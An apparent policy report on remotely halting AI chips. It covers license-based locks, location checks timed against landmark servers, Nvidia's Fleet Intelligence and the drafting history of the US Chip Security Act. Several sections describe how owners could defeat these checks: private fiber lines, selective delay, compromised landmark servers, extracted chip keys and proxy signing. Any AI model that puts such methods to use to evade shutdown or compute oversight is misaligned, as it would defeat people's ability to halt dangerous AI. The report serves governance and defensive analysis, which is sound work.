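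A large signing service could handle the highest rate in the table, but the service must also be secure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping the signing keys in hardware security modules, hardened devices that sign messages without revealing the key. It also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing. If three parties each had to sign every license separately, the rate for hourly licenses would rise to 833,000 signatures a second.

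The service would also need spare capacity. Embedded locks return to zero when a chip loses power, so after a power failure a data center with 100,000 of these chips would request 100 million licenses at once. A service built for the average load of 23,000 signatures a second would need 72 minutes to sign them, even if it did nothing else.

Some locks can accept only a limited number of licenses, which limits how short each license can be. If a firmware lock uses up one bit of write-once memory per license, and the chip has 100 bits to spare for a five-year life, each license has to last at least 18 days.

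*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes another such case, a security block that uses no cryptography and is meant to keep working if somebody breaks the mathematics behind the others. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. Under the paper's plan, licenses would be renewed monthly, with an allowance of 100 over five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. Daily renewals would reveal as much in 100 days. Such a block could therefore take a month to enforce a halt. While the faster blocks in the same chip still worked, they would stop it sooner, because the chip needs all its main parts to compute correctly. If an attacker had broken the cryptography, though, only the monthly blocks could enforce the halt.

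The biggest drawback of short licenses is probably that they make chips less reliable. A chip responds the same way to a deliberate halt and a broken license server, because no license arrives in either case. For every chip to keep running through a server failure of D hours, each must always have at least D hours of permission in reserve. With that reserve, no chip will stop until D hours after a deliberate order, and the last will stop after D + L.

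If chips had four-hour licenses and always kept two hours in reserve, a halt would begin after two hours and finish after six. But if the license service failed for more than two hours, lawful users' chips would also start to shut down, with a quarter of all chips stopping every hour. A reserve long enough to cover a two-day failure would delay the start of a halt by two days. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests delivering licenses by satellite link or hand-carried storage device when the network is down. Because these take time to arrange, the paper recommends licenses that last for days.

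Expired files already cause outages of this kind by accident. On December 6, 2018, customers of O2, a British mobile phone company, lost data service for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied the network software, said the main cause was an expired certificate, a signed file that marks software or a machine as trusted until a set date.

Disagreement could have the same effect as a breakdown. Aarne and Petrie consider flexHEG devices whose rules expire unless several parties approve an update. If the parties could not agree on the next update, every device would lock down, and one party could use that threat to win concessions. The parties could extend the old rules while they negotiated, but they might then secretly approve both an extension and an update, leaving different chips under different rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could attest to the version they are running, and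 that each party's signing key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs. An extension would also postpone the date when the chips would stop without further approval.

The flexHEG's baseline ruleset would soften the trade-off by letting approved models keep running after a license expires. Most chips that only run models might then need no license, and only developers would have to apply for one. A server failure would do less harm, so the authorizer could set a shorter license period for the chips that did need one. But nobody could withdraw the approvals, and Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. If the emergency came from an approved model, withholding licenses would not stop that model.

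The authorizer could also shorten the licenses when danger seems to be growing. In Petrie's firmware design, each license file specifies its own allowance, so the authorizer could switch from week-long to hour-long licenses without changing the chips. But the old licenses would have to run out first. With 6.8-day licenses and none in storage, the authorizer would need almost a week's warning before it could be sure of stopping every chip within an hour. A chip that kept its license records in 100 bits of write-once memory could also run on hourly licenses for only about four days before using up that memory.

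### Idle chips and power cuts

The effects of idleness and power cuts are inferences from the published designs, since nobody has built a chip on which to test them.

The halt times in the table apply to chips that work continuously. An embedded security block subtracts one from its allowance for each operation, so its license should not run out while the chip is idle. A chip with six hours of work left could sit idle for a month after the halt order, as long as it stayed switched on, and then do its six hours. In the firmware design, an idle chip's license would run down only if the cycle counter kept running.

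This kind of license limits the total work a chip can do, but not the date by which that work must end. That may be enough to stop a large training run, which needs a lot of work from many chips at once, but it is less useful against a dangerous model that already exists. If licenses are renewed twice a day, each chip has an average of six hours of work left when the order to halt comes. An owner who used 1,000 such chips one after another could keep a one-chip program running for 6,000 hours, or 250 days. An eight-chip program would last about a month. Barnett and colleagues also argue that once dangerous systems exist, an authority has to restrict the running of models, and limits on training matter less.

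A meter that measured clock time, which O'Gara and colleagues include among the possible meters, would avoid this problem because it would run down whether or not the chip was busy. The chip would need a clock that the owner could not slow down or reset, even with the power off.

Even a brief power cut resets an embedded lock's allowance to zero, which could shorten the wait for a halt from days to minutes. An ordinary chip, by contrast, would start working again as soon as the power came back.

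However, the authority would have to cut all the power, and large data centers have backup supplies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, describes an emergency shutdown that unplugs a data center from its primary and backup power supplies. A power company could cut the primary supply from outside, but cutting the backup might require people on site. Outsiders could probably check the result by measuring how much power the site drew, if they knew what generators it had, and perhaps by looking for heat. Unplugging the whole building would also stop any unrelated computing inside, so Scher and Thiergart stress keeping AI chips apart from other important systems. Alternatively, staff could unplug only the AI servers, and cameras or inspectors could confirm this.

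A power cut would have less effect on a chip with a firmware lock. The chip would lose the rest of its current license but load the next stored one when it restarted. With four licenses in reserve, it would resume working after each of the first four power cuts and lock after the fifth.

### Sites with no outside connection

An air-gapped site has no outside network connection, so a shutdown command cannot reach it. *Securing Intelligence*, a report sponsored by the US Air Force's AI program, recommends air-gapped AI for national defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends a related type of site for national security and emergency response. These sites would run finished models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND finds that they can be built today with proven technology.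 Some of the most sensitive AI work may therefore happen at sites that shutdown commands cannot easily reach.

Licenses can still reach chips at an offline site. With the firmware lock, the owner would collect the chips' ID numbers and send them to the regulator from a computer elsewhere, by email or through a web portal. The regulator would return the license files, and staff would carry them into the site on a storage device. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect that people could deliver licenses on physical media and handle the periodic requests. Once the regulator has the ID numbers, it can issue further licenses without receiving anything new from the chips.

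Each time a site renews an embedded lock, it must send the latest nonces to the authorizer and get them back signed. The nonces would fit easily on a memory stick, but a secure site may be reluctant to let one leave the building twice a day.

Travel time puts a lower limit on the license period. Suppose a round trip takes a day, including security checks, and a chip can have only one request open at a time. A 12-hour license would leave the chip idle for half of each day. The site would need longer licenses or, with a firmware lock, a stock of licenses. Either way, the chips hardest to reach with a command would also take the longest to stop by withholding licenses.

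Unused licenses can accumulate even if the owner does not intend to cheat. Suppose a regulator issues a chip one license a week, each good for a week of continuous work. If the chip works only half the time, it will use 26 licenses in a year and have 26 left over, enough for another six months of nonstop work after a halt. Approved owners also have good reasons to ask for spares, because the firmware lock discards the rest of a license whenever the chip powers off and an isolated site cannot wait for a courier after every repair. Petrie expects that some owners might save licenses deliberately in case approvals stopped. Owners could not pool their spares, since each license works on only one chip.

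Petrie's remedy is attestation. Before issuing more licenses, the regulator would require evidence, signed by the chip, that it had used the earlier ones. Because license numbers only go up, the regulator could subtract the last number used from the last number issued. If it had issued license 40 and the chip had reached license 37, the chip could have at most three left. If the regulator never allowed more than m unused licenses per chip, a continuously working chip would stop within (m + 1)L of a halt order, where L is the length of a license. With one spare and 6.8-day licenses, the limit is just under 14 days.

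The signed statement would have to leave the site by the same slow route as everything else, but it would still be useful if it arrived late. The chip might have used more licenses in the meantime, so the statement could overestimate the remaining stock but not underestimate it. The method depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because an owner who extracted the key could sign a false statement and keep the licenses.

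Users can't stockpile license files for embedded locks, because each license fits only one nonce. But each valid license adds to a block's allowance inside the chip, and the published rules set no upper limit on that allowance. A lightly used chip that stayed switched on and kept renewing could therefore accumulate weeks of permission. To prevent this, the authorizer could check how much the chip had been used before each renewal, or the designer could cap the allowance at one license period.

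A halt at an isolated site would also be hard to confirm. The authority would know when it issued the last license, but it would receive no signal when the chips stopped. Rival governments would each want proof that the other had stopped issuing licenses. Petrie and colleagues note that a license is good evidence that somebody issued it, but that proving nobody has issued one is technically harder.

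## Finding out where the chips are

An authority can stop every chip that has a license lock by withholding all new licenses, without knowing where any of the chips are. It needs to know their locations if it wants to stop only some of them, such as those in a country that has broken an agreement. Single-chip licenses like Petrie's let the authority renew the licenses of some chips and refuse others, but to choose by location it must know where the chip with each ID is.

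Knowing where a chip is does not stop it from running. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says a regulator could respond to a chip in the wrong place by sending investigators, slowing the chip's connections to other chips, or disabling it until its owner proved where it was. Printer makers already sell ink cartridges that work only in one region. Slowing or disabling an AI chip would require a lock like those described above.

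A very secure lock might make location checks unnecessary. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a strong flexHEG would let an authority govern a chip remotely and trust that nobody had tampered with it, wherever it was.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user, because a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat verifying a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks. To halt one developer, an authority would need cloud companies' customer records as well as the chips' locations.

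### Timing a reply

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips. Its signals rarely reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. Most proposals instead rely on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby.

IAPS describes the method in outline. A later design, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics to fill in practical details. A typical check would go like this:

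1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the nonce with its own private key, which its maker installed, and sends back the signature.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
5. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by 200 km per millisecond. The chip cannot be farther away than that.
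6. The server repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a reply down.
7. Other landmark servers do the same. Each one's limit is a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 km of distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It could be much closer, because a slow connection also delays the reply.

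Suppose a company in Malaysia buys AI chips, and a landmark server in Singapore requires them to reply within 5 milliseconds. Any chip that passes is within 500 km. Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, is inside the limit. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber. Even a radio or laser link at the full speed of light would take more than 17 milliseconds, so no equipment could get a chip in Shenzhen through this test.

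The timer keeps running while the chip computes its signature and routers pass the messages along. Each millisecond of this delay adds 100 km to the estimated distance. For the chip in Kuala Lumpur, the journey alone takes 3 milliseconds, which leaves 2 for everything else. If signing took 3, the chip would fail even though its reported location was true. The regulator could raise the limit to 10 milliseconds and still exclude Shenzhen by a wide margin.

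Near a border there is much less room for error. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland, so one millisecond of processing time adds as much delay as the whole distance between them. The server could subtract the usual signing time from each measurement, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

Indirect routes can add far more delay. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that traveled 11,050 km, though the cities are 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

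The test can work despite this, as IAPS showed with real delays between data centers and a server in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the sender within 933 km of Osaka, too close to be in China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, so that limit is more than three times the real distance. Even with this error, of the two chips, only the one in Tokyo could prove that it was not in China.

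In 2024 IAPS expected that several dozen landmark servers would be enough to check for smuggled chips worldwide, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is small for a company of Nvidia's size.

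### How an owner could fake a location

An owner can delay replies by holding them back or sending them by a longer route, but this only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. It doesn't help the owner of a chip in Shenzhen, who needs the chip to look closer to Singapore than it is.

Writers disagree about whether an owner can do that. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which a company that sells location technology helped produce, calls it physically impossible. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fiber lines could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. Both can be right, because the answer depends on how the server converts time into distance. If the server uses the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond, a faster fiber line can at best bring the estimate down to the true distance.

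Many systems try to draw smaller circles by learning how long messages between known places normally take. In the later *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server sets the maximum distance for each delay so that about 95% of past measurements fall below it. A chip on an unusually direct private line could be farther away than that maximum. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a government or large company could easily afford.

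The safer calculation makes more chips fail even when they are where their owners say they are. To allow for radio and laser links, the server would have to assume that signals travel 300 km per millisecond, which makes every circle 50% wider. The limit for the chip in Tokyo would grow from 933 km to 1,400 km, and the circle would include parts of China. After experimenting with real delays, IAPS concluded that perhaps more than half of such checks would fail to clear a chip that was in its declared location. A landmark server in Tokyo would fix this case, so a regulator that wants both certainty and few false alarms needs servers close to the chips.

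Owners can also delay a chip's replies to some servers more than others, which shifts its estimated location. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Adding delay cannot defeat a fixed time limit like the one in Singapore, because a late reply fails the check.

Taking over the landmark servers would be more effective. According to another study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of them could move the estimated location by about 700 km. GeoComply suggests that the servers regularly time one another to detect any that give false readings.

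The method also depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. Suppose the owner of a chip in Shenzhen sets up an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it. Without the key, the computer has to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signature. But if the owner had extracted the key, the computer could sign the nonce at once, and the chip would appear to be in Singapore.

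The signature has to be part of the timed reply. If the server timed a plain message and checked the signature separately, the computer in Singapore could answer the timed message while the chip in Shenzhen supplied the signature. Most GPUs cannot handle network messages and rely on the main processor (CPU) of the machine they are installed in. In the later design, the CPU would relay signatures but never hold the key.

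### Tests on real chips

A small team of data center security specialists has demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which Transformer takes as a sign that a regulator could use existing infrastructure.

Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as rudimentary, and neither they nor Transformer gives a measured accuracy for it. The foundation's figure of about 60 miles (97 km) is for the method in general, as is the 50-mile figure in *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in a location check, but not that the check would withstand an owner trying to cheat.

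Measurements on other hardware suggest that accuracy of 50 or 60 miles is realistic where landmark servers are plentiful. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites research that achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe using 80 servers. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested rented Nvidia GPUs with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices worldwide. In one test, 169 devices timed their connections to a machine with a B200, a Blackwell chip. One device recorded a reply that was impossibly fast for its listed distance from the machine, probably because the listed location was wrong, so the researchers discarded that result. The other 168 results placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations.

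The result depended heavily on where the devices were. The device nearest the B200 received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the chip was at most 79 km away. For an older V100, the limit from the nearest device was 298 km, and the machine's location was accurate to within 270 km. In another test, a machine in Sofia contacted 30 servers itself. The tightest limit placed it within 3,168 km of a server, and the test could not rule out that the machine was in Reykjavik.

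These figures locate the machine, but not necessarily the GPU, because the timed replies came from the machine's network connection and were not signed by a key in the GPU. To identify the GPU, Alpay and Alpay measured tiny differences in how quickly parts of the chip reach its memory, a pattern that can act as a fingerprint. That measurement takes seconds, much too long to usefully limit how far away the GPU could be. A dishonest host might therefore be able to answer the timed messages in one place and run the fingerprint test in another. Alpay and Alpay recommend the method for cooperative hosts and acknowledge that other hosts could refuse to run it or cut the power.

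### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, began as a maintenance tool. A program on the customer's server reports each GPU's workload, power use, temperature, memory and errors to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia's product description also lists integrity checks, run daily or on demand, in which the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. To locate chips, the software uses Nvidia's servers as landmarks, according to a Reuters report summarized in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The product description gives no figure for how accurate the locations are.

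The signed integrity checks work on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on the H100 and related chips. An H100 can still send data to the service, but Nvidia has less protection against customers falsifying it. An Nvidia official said the company was considering options for older chips, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*.

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. In *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, Nvidia states that the software cannot change how a GPU is set up or operates, and that Nvidia GPUs have no kill switches. The program on the customer's server only reads data, and Nvidia has published its source code so customers can check this.

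Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that the non-US neoclouds that must now run the tool will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company previously opposed tighter controls. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly also have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

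The tool still covers fewer GPUs than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia operates in its own cloud service. The new rule will raise the number, but it does not apply to American cloud companies or to developers that run their own chips. It therefore probably excludes most of the computing that the leading American laboratories use. A neocloud that removed the software would risk its relationship with Nvidia, but its chips would keep running, and Nvidia would know only that they had stopped reporting.

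### When a chip stops answering

A chip may fail to respond to a location check because a smuggler has taken it or because its owner has unplugged it to avoid the check. The network may also be down, a firewall may be blocking the server's messages, or the chip may be broken. Chips at lawful air-gapped sites would normally not respond. Chips in crates or warehouses cannot respond either, so location checks would miss a theft during shipping until somebody noticed that the chip had never come online.

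Broken chips alone would cause regular false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year, more than one a day, without any wrongdoing.

For this reason, the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist. Owners would also have to report when they sold or retired a chip. If doubts remained, an auditor could ask staff to walk through the data center with a live camera. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code, because AI can now generate convincing live video.

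For a stronger check, BIS could ask to see the chip itself. It would choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The deadline is short so that an owner would struggle to bring a chip back from another country in time. This check also works for broken chips and air-gapped sites, because the chip does not need to run or connect to a network. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, 22 random requests would have about a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip.

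Inspectors can also visit the site, but they can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly passed off non-working copies with matching serial-number stickers as the real servers, which had already left for China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

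The table shows how long it might take to find out why a chip isn't responding. The return deadline and the hours or days of repeated checks come from the published proposals, and the other times are inferences.

| Reason for silence | What would settle it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network fault | Repeated location checks | Hours or days |
| Broken chip | Sending in the chip | 24–48 hours to ship it |
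| Shipping or storage | Shipping records, then a location check after installation | Until the chip is online |
| Lawful offline site | An audit, or sending in a sample of chips | 24–48 hours to ship a sample, longer for an audit |
| Theft or smuggling | A missed return deadline, then an investigation | About two days to confirm suspicion, longer to find the chip |

In an emergency that called for a halt within hours, most of these answers would come too late. An authority trying to stop the chips in one country would have to decide whether to renew the licenses of chips that had not responded to the location check, without knowing where they were. Refusing them all would also stop lawful users whose network had failed, while renewing them would let an owner escape the halt by disconnecting from the check while still collecting licenses.

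Location records made before the order comes would let the authority act at once, even if the owner had just cut the connection. Nobody can move a data center with 100,000 chips overnight, so a location confirmed a week earlier would probably still be correct. The records would be less reliable for small groups of chips, which a truck could carry away in a day.

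## What US law would require of chip makers

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for AI chips that leave the United States. It is close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. No version would require a lock, although the first, from May 2025, would have ordered a study that could have led to one.

### From a House bill to the defense package

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025. A week later, eight House members, four from each party, introduced a similar bill, Nellis reported for Reuters. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, led the group.

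The bill's sponsors wanted to stop smuggling. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, which lobbies for the bill, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025. By the end of February 2026, Cotton had ten cosponsors, six Republicans and four Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The members quoted in the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), spoke of smuggling, espionage and competition with China, but did not mention halting AI in an emergency.

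Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga drafted a version for the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In July, Senate leaders planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of changes to their own defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Sen. Jim Banks's website. The White House opposed all three bills, Semafor reported in August, while three conservative groups pressed House leaders to keep them. By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, as Cooper and Burke note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

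Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip bills for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defense bill. The final text was not yet public on December 4. Bloomberg expected it within days, after which both chambers would still have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

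The final wording may differ from Huizenga's June amendment, which is the most recent full text available.

### Which chips, and what counts as a check

The June amendment covers chips in the export-control categories for advanced AI processors, and computers that contain them, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centers. It leaves out ordinary central processors and chips that route network traffic. The duty applies to the company that designs a chip, so it would cover Nvidia but not a factory that only manufactures Nvidia's designs.

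The rule would apply when someone exports a chip, sends it on to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. The company would then need a "chip security mechanism" to verify that the chip had not gone to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary of Commerce names. Huizenga's amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

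- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization that the Secretary considers reliable
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

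Any one of these could be enough. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia might only have to sign periodic statements, provided it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The amendment sets no minimum frequency for audits or statements. If the Commerce Department required them once a year, its information about some chips could be almost a year old when an emergency began.

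The original, stricter bill would have required every covered chip to have a location-verification mechanism before export. The committee's March 2026 version already allowed audits and legal attestations instead of location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

### Deadlines and the duty to report

The bill's wording became looser over time. The table compares the original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) with Huizenga's August 2025 draft for an earlier defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), and the June 2026 amendment. Deadlines run from the day the law takes effect unless otherwise noted.

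| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks required | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Reporting of diverted chips | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce may require it |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| If the study finds a suitable one | Commerce must require it within 2 more years | Commerce must require it within 2 more years | Commerce may require it within 2 more years |
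| Changing how smuggled chips work | Part of the study | No longer listed | No longer listed |

If the president signed the June version on December 31, 2026, the Commerce Department would have until late July 2027 to recommend mechanisms to Congress and until late September to propose regulations. The final rule would be due at the end of 2027. The first study of stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2028, and a requirement based on that study could take until the end of 2030. These dates are deadlines, so the department could move faster.

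The early versions required exporters to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. FDD Action describes a similar requirement in the March 2026 text. The June amendment lets the department decide whether to require reports.

The optional duty would cover more cases, however. A company would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, even without evidence of theft. The company would first get a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. Some allowance is necessary because many of the chips that failed to answer a signal would just be switched off. The largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But a longer allowance would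 delay officials in learning that a chip was missing.

The amendment would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Anyone involved in designing, selling, shipping or guarding the chips would have to supply information on request. This record would probably help more in an emergency than anything else in the Act, though the department would not have to create it.

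A company that broke the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and face that law's existing penalties, but the chip would keep working.

The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if other export powers had not dealt with the problem of rival foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation.

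### What the bill says about disabling chips

The May 2025 bill came closest to remote disablement. It called for a study that would cover, among other things, ways to verify what a chip was computing and, for illicitly acquired chips, "methods to modify the functionality." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the bill in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, took this phrase to mean either reduced performance or a kill switch, which is a natural reading. The department would have had to require any mechanism it found appropriate, so a lock could have become mandatory for exported chips within about three years of the law taking effect.

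A marked-up draft of July 15, 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), still includes the study of modified chips, but Huizenga left it out of the August text. The purpose of the study also changed, from preventing and hindering unauthorized use to detecting diversion.

The July draft also added a kill-switch clause, which the June 2026 amendment keeps almost unchanged. Under that clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. A companion clause uses the same wording for any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

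Under the 2025 draft, the Act can't be read as an order to require kill switches, but the draft doesn't forbid chipmakers to build them. It also leaves the Secretary's other powers under export law unchanged. CSIS described the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but that is stronger than the wording, which doesn't mention due process.

The June amendment may leave some room for a lock in the later study. The Secretary would still examine "any other method" suitable for preventing unauthorized use of chips, and could then require improvements without being directed to. A Secretary who wanted an off-switch might argue that the clause rules out only a duty to impose one. That would probably be hard to defend in court, since Congress would have named kill switches as its first example of what it was not asking for.

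The first round of mechanisms could not include a new kind of lock that exists only as a published design, because the amendment limits that round to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. Location software meets that test.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main American trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026. Nvidia is a member. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association also signed a letter with CCIA and other industry groups asking Congress to have industry and NIST, the US government's standards agency, evaluate the technology before requiring it.

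Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

Foster leads the bill in the House and has an interest in showing that it is practical, so an unwritten remark would be weak evidence by itself. Other evidence supports the remark. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling location checks in software "technically feasible to develop." Nvidia also announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025, three months before the association's statement.

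The two sides were partly talking about different things. Neuffer objected to mechanisms on the chip, whereas Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's server and uses security features the chip already has. The cost also depends on whether a mechanism needs new hardware. CSIS estimates that a firmware update for rapid location checks would cost under $1 million. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and major design changes take two to three years to reach validation. The original 180-day deadline was therefore realistic for software but not for new hardware.

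The later drafts largely answered this objection. They doubled the deadline, accepted audits and company statements, and did not call for new hardware. A company that still found tracking infeasible could propose another way to account for its chips. The bill also had some industry support. In June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would bring "increased sales" and "faster export approvals", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

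### Foster's planned operating license

The US proposal closest to remote disablement is a bill that Foster has not yet introduced. Foster told MIT Technology Review about plans for stricter legislation in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. According to Newsroom America, a check would verify the license before the chip could connect.

In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, published shortly before the House bill appeared in May 2025, Foster described a plan for regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping a chip from starting up if it was not properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act made only the tracking a firm requirement.

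No text of the new bill is public, so it is unclear what an unlicensed chip could not connect to. If the license check blocked links between chips, an unlicensed GPU could still run a small model by itself but could not join a large training run. If it blocked only internet access, an offline data center might not be affected.

How quickly the license could stop a chip depends on when the chip checks it. If each chip had to show a license only when it started up or joined a network, refusing a license would keep new chips out, but a running cluster could continue until someone restarted or disconnected it. If the license also expired every 12 hours and the chip stopped without a new one, it would work like the chip licenses in Petrie's design, and a halt could take about half a day. A legal requirement to hold an operating license would not give an authority either result unless the bill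 also specified the lock.

The bill would also have to cover chips in the United States to affect the leading American laboratories. Foster's 2025 plan tied the start-up check to export controls, which would exclude domestic chips. Requiring a license to operate any advanced GPU, anywhere, would go much further and probably meet much stronger opposition.

Even a successful bill would take time. The Chip Security Act had broad support and did not require a lock, yet it took about 19 months to get from introduction to the final negotiations over the defense bill. At the same pace, a bill Foster introduced in January 2027 would reach that stage in August 2028. A one-year deadline for the regulations would add at least another year, and chipmakers would also need time to build the lock.

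### What a shutdown would still lack

If Congress passes the June version, the Commerce Department could know much more about where exported AI chips are, but it would have no way to shut them down remotely. A missing chip would lead to a report, an investigation and perhaps a penalty. To stop the chip from running, an authority would still have to persuade its owner, cut its power or send people to the site.

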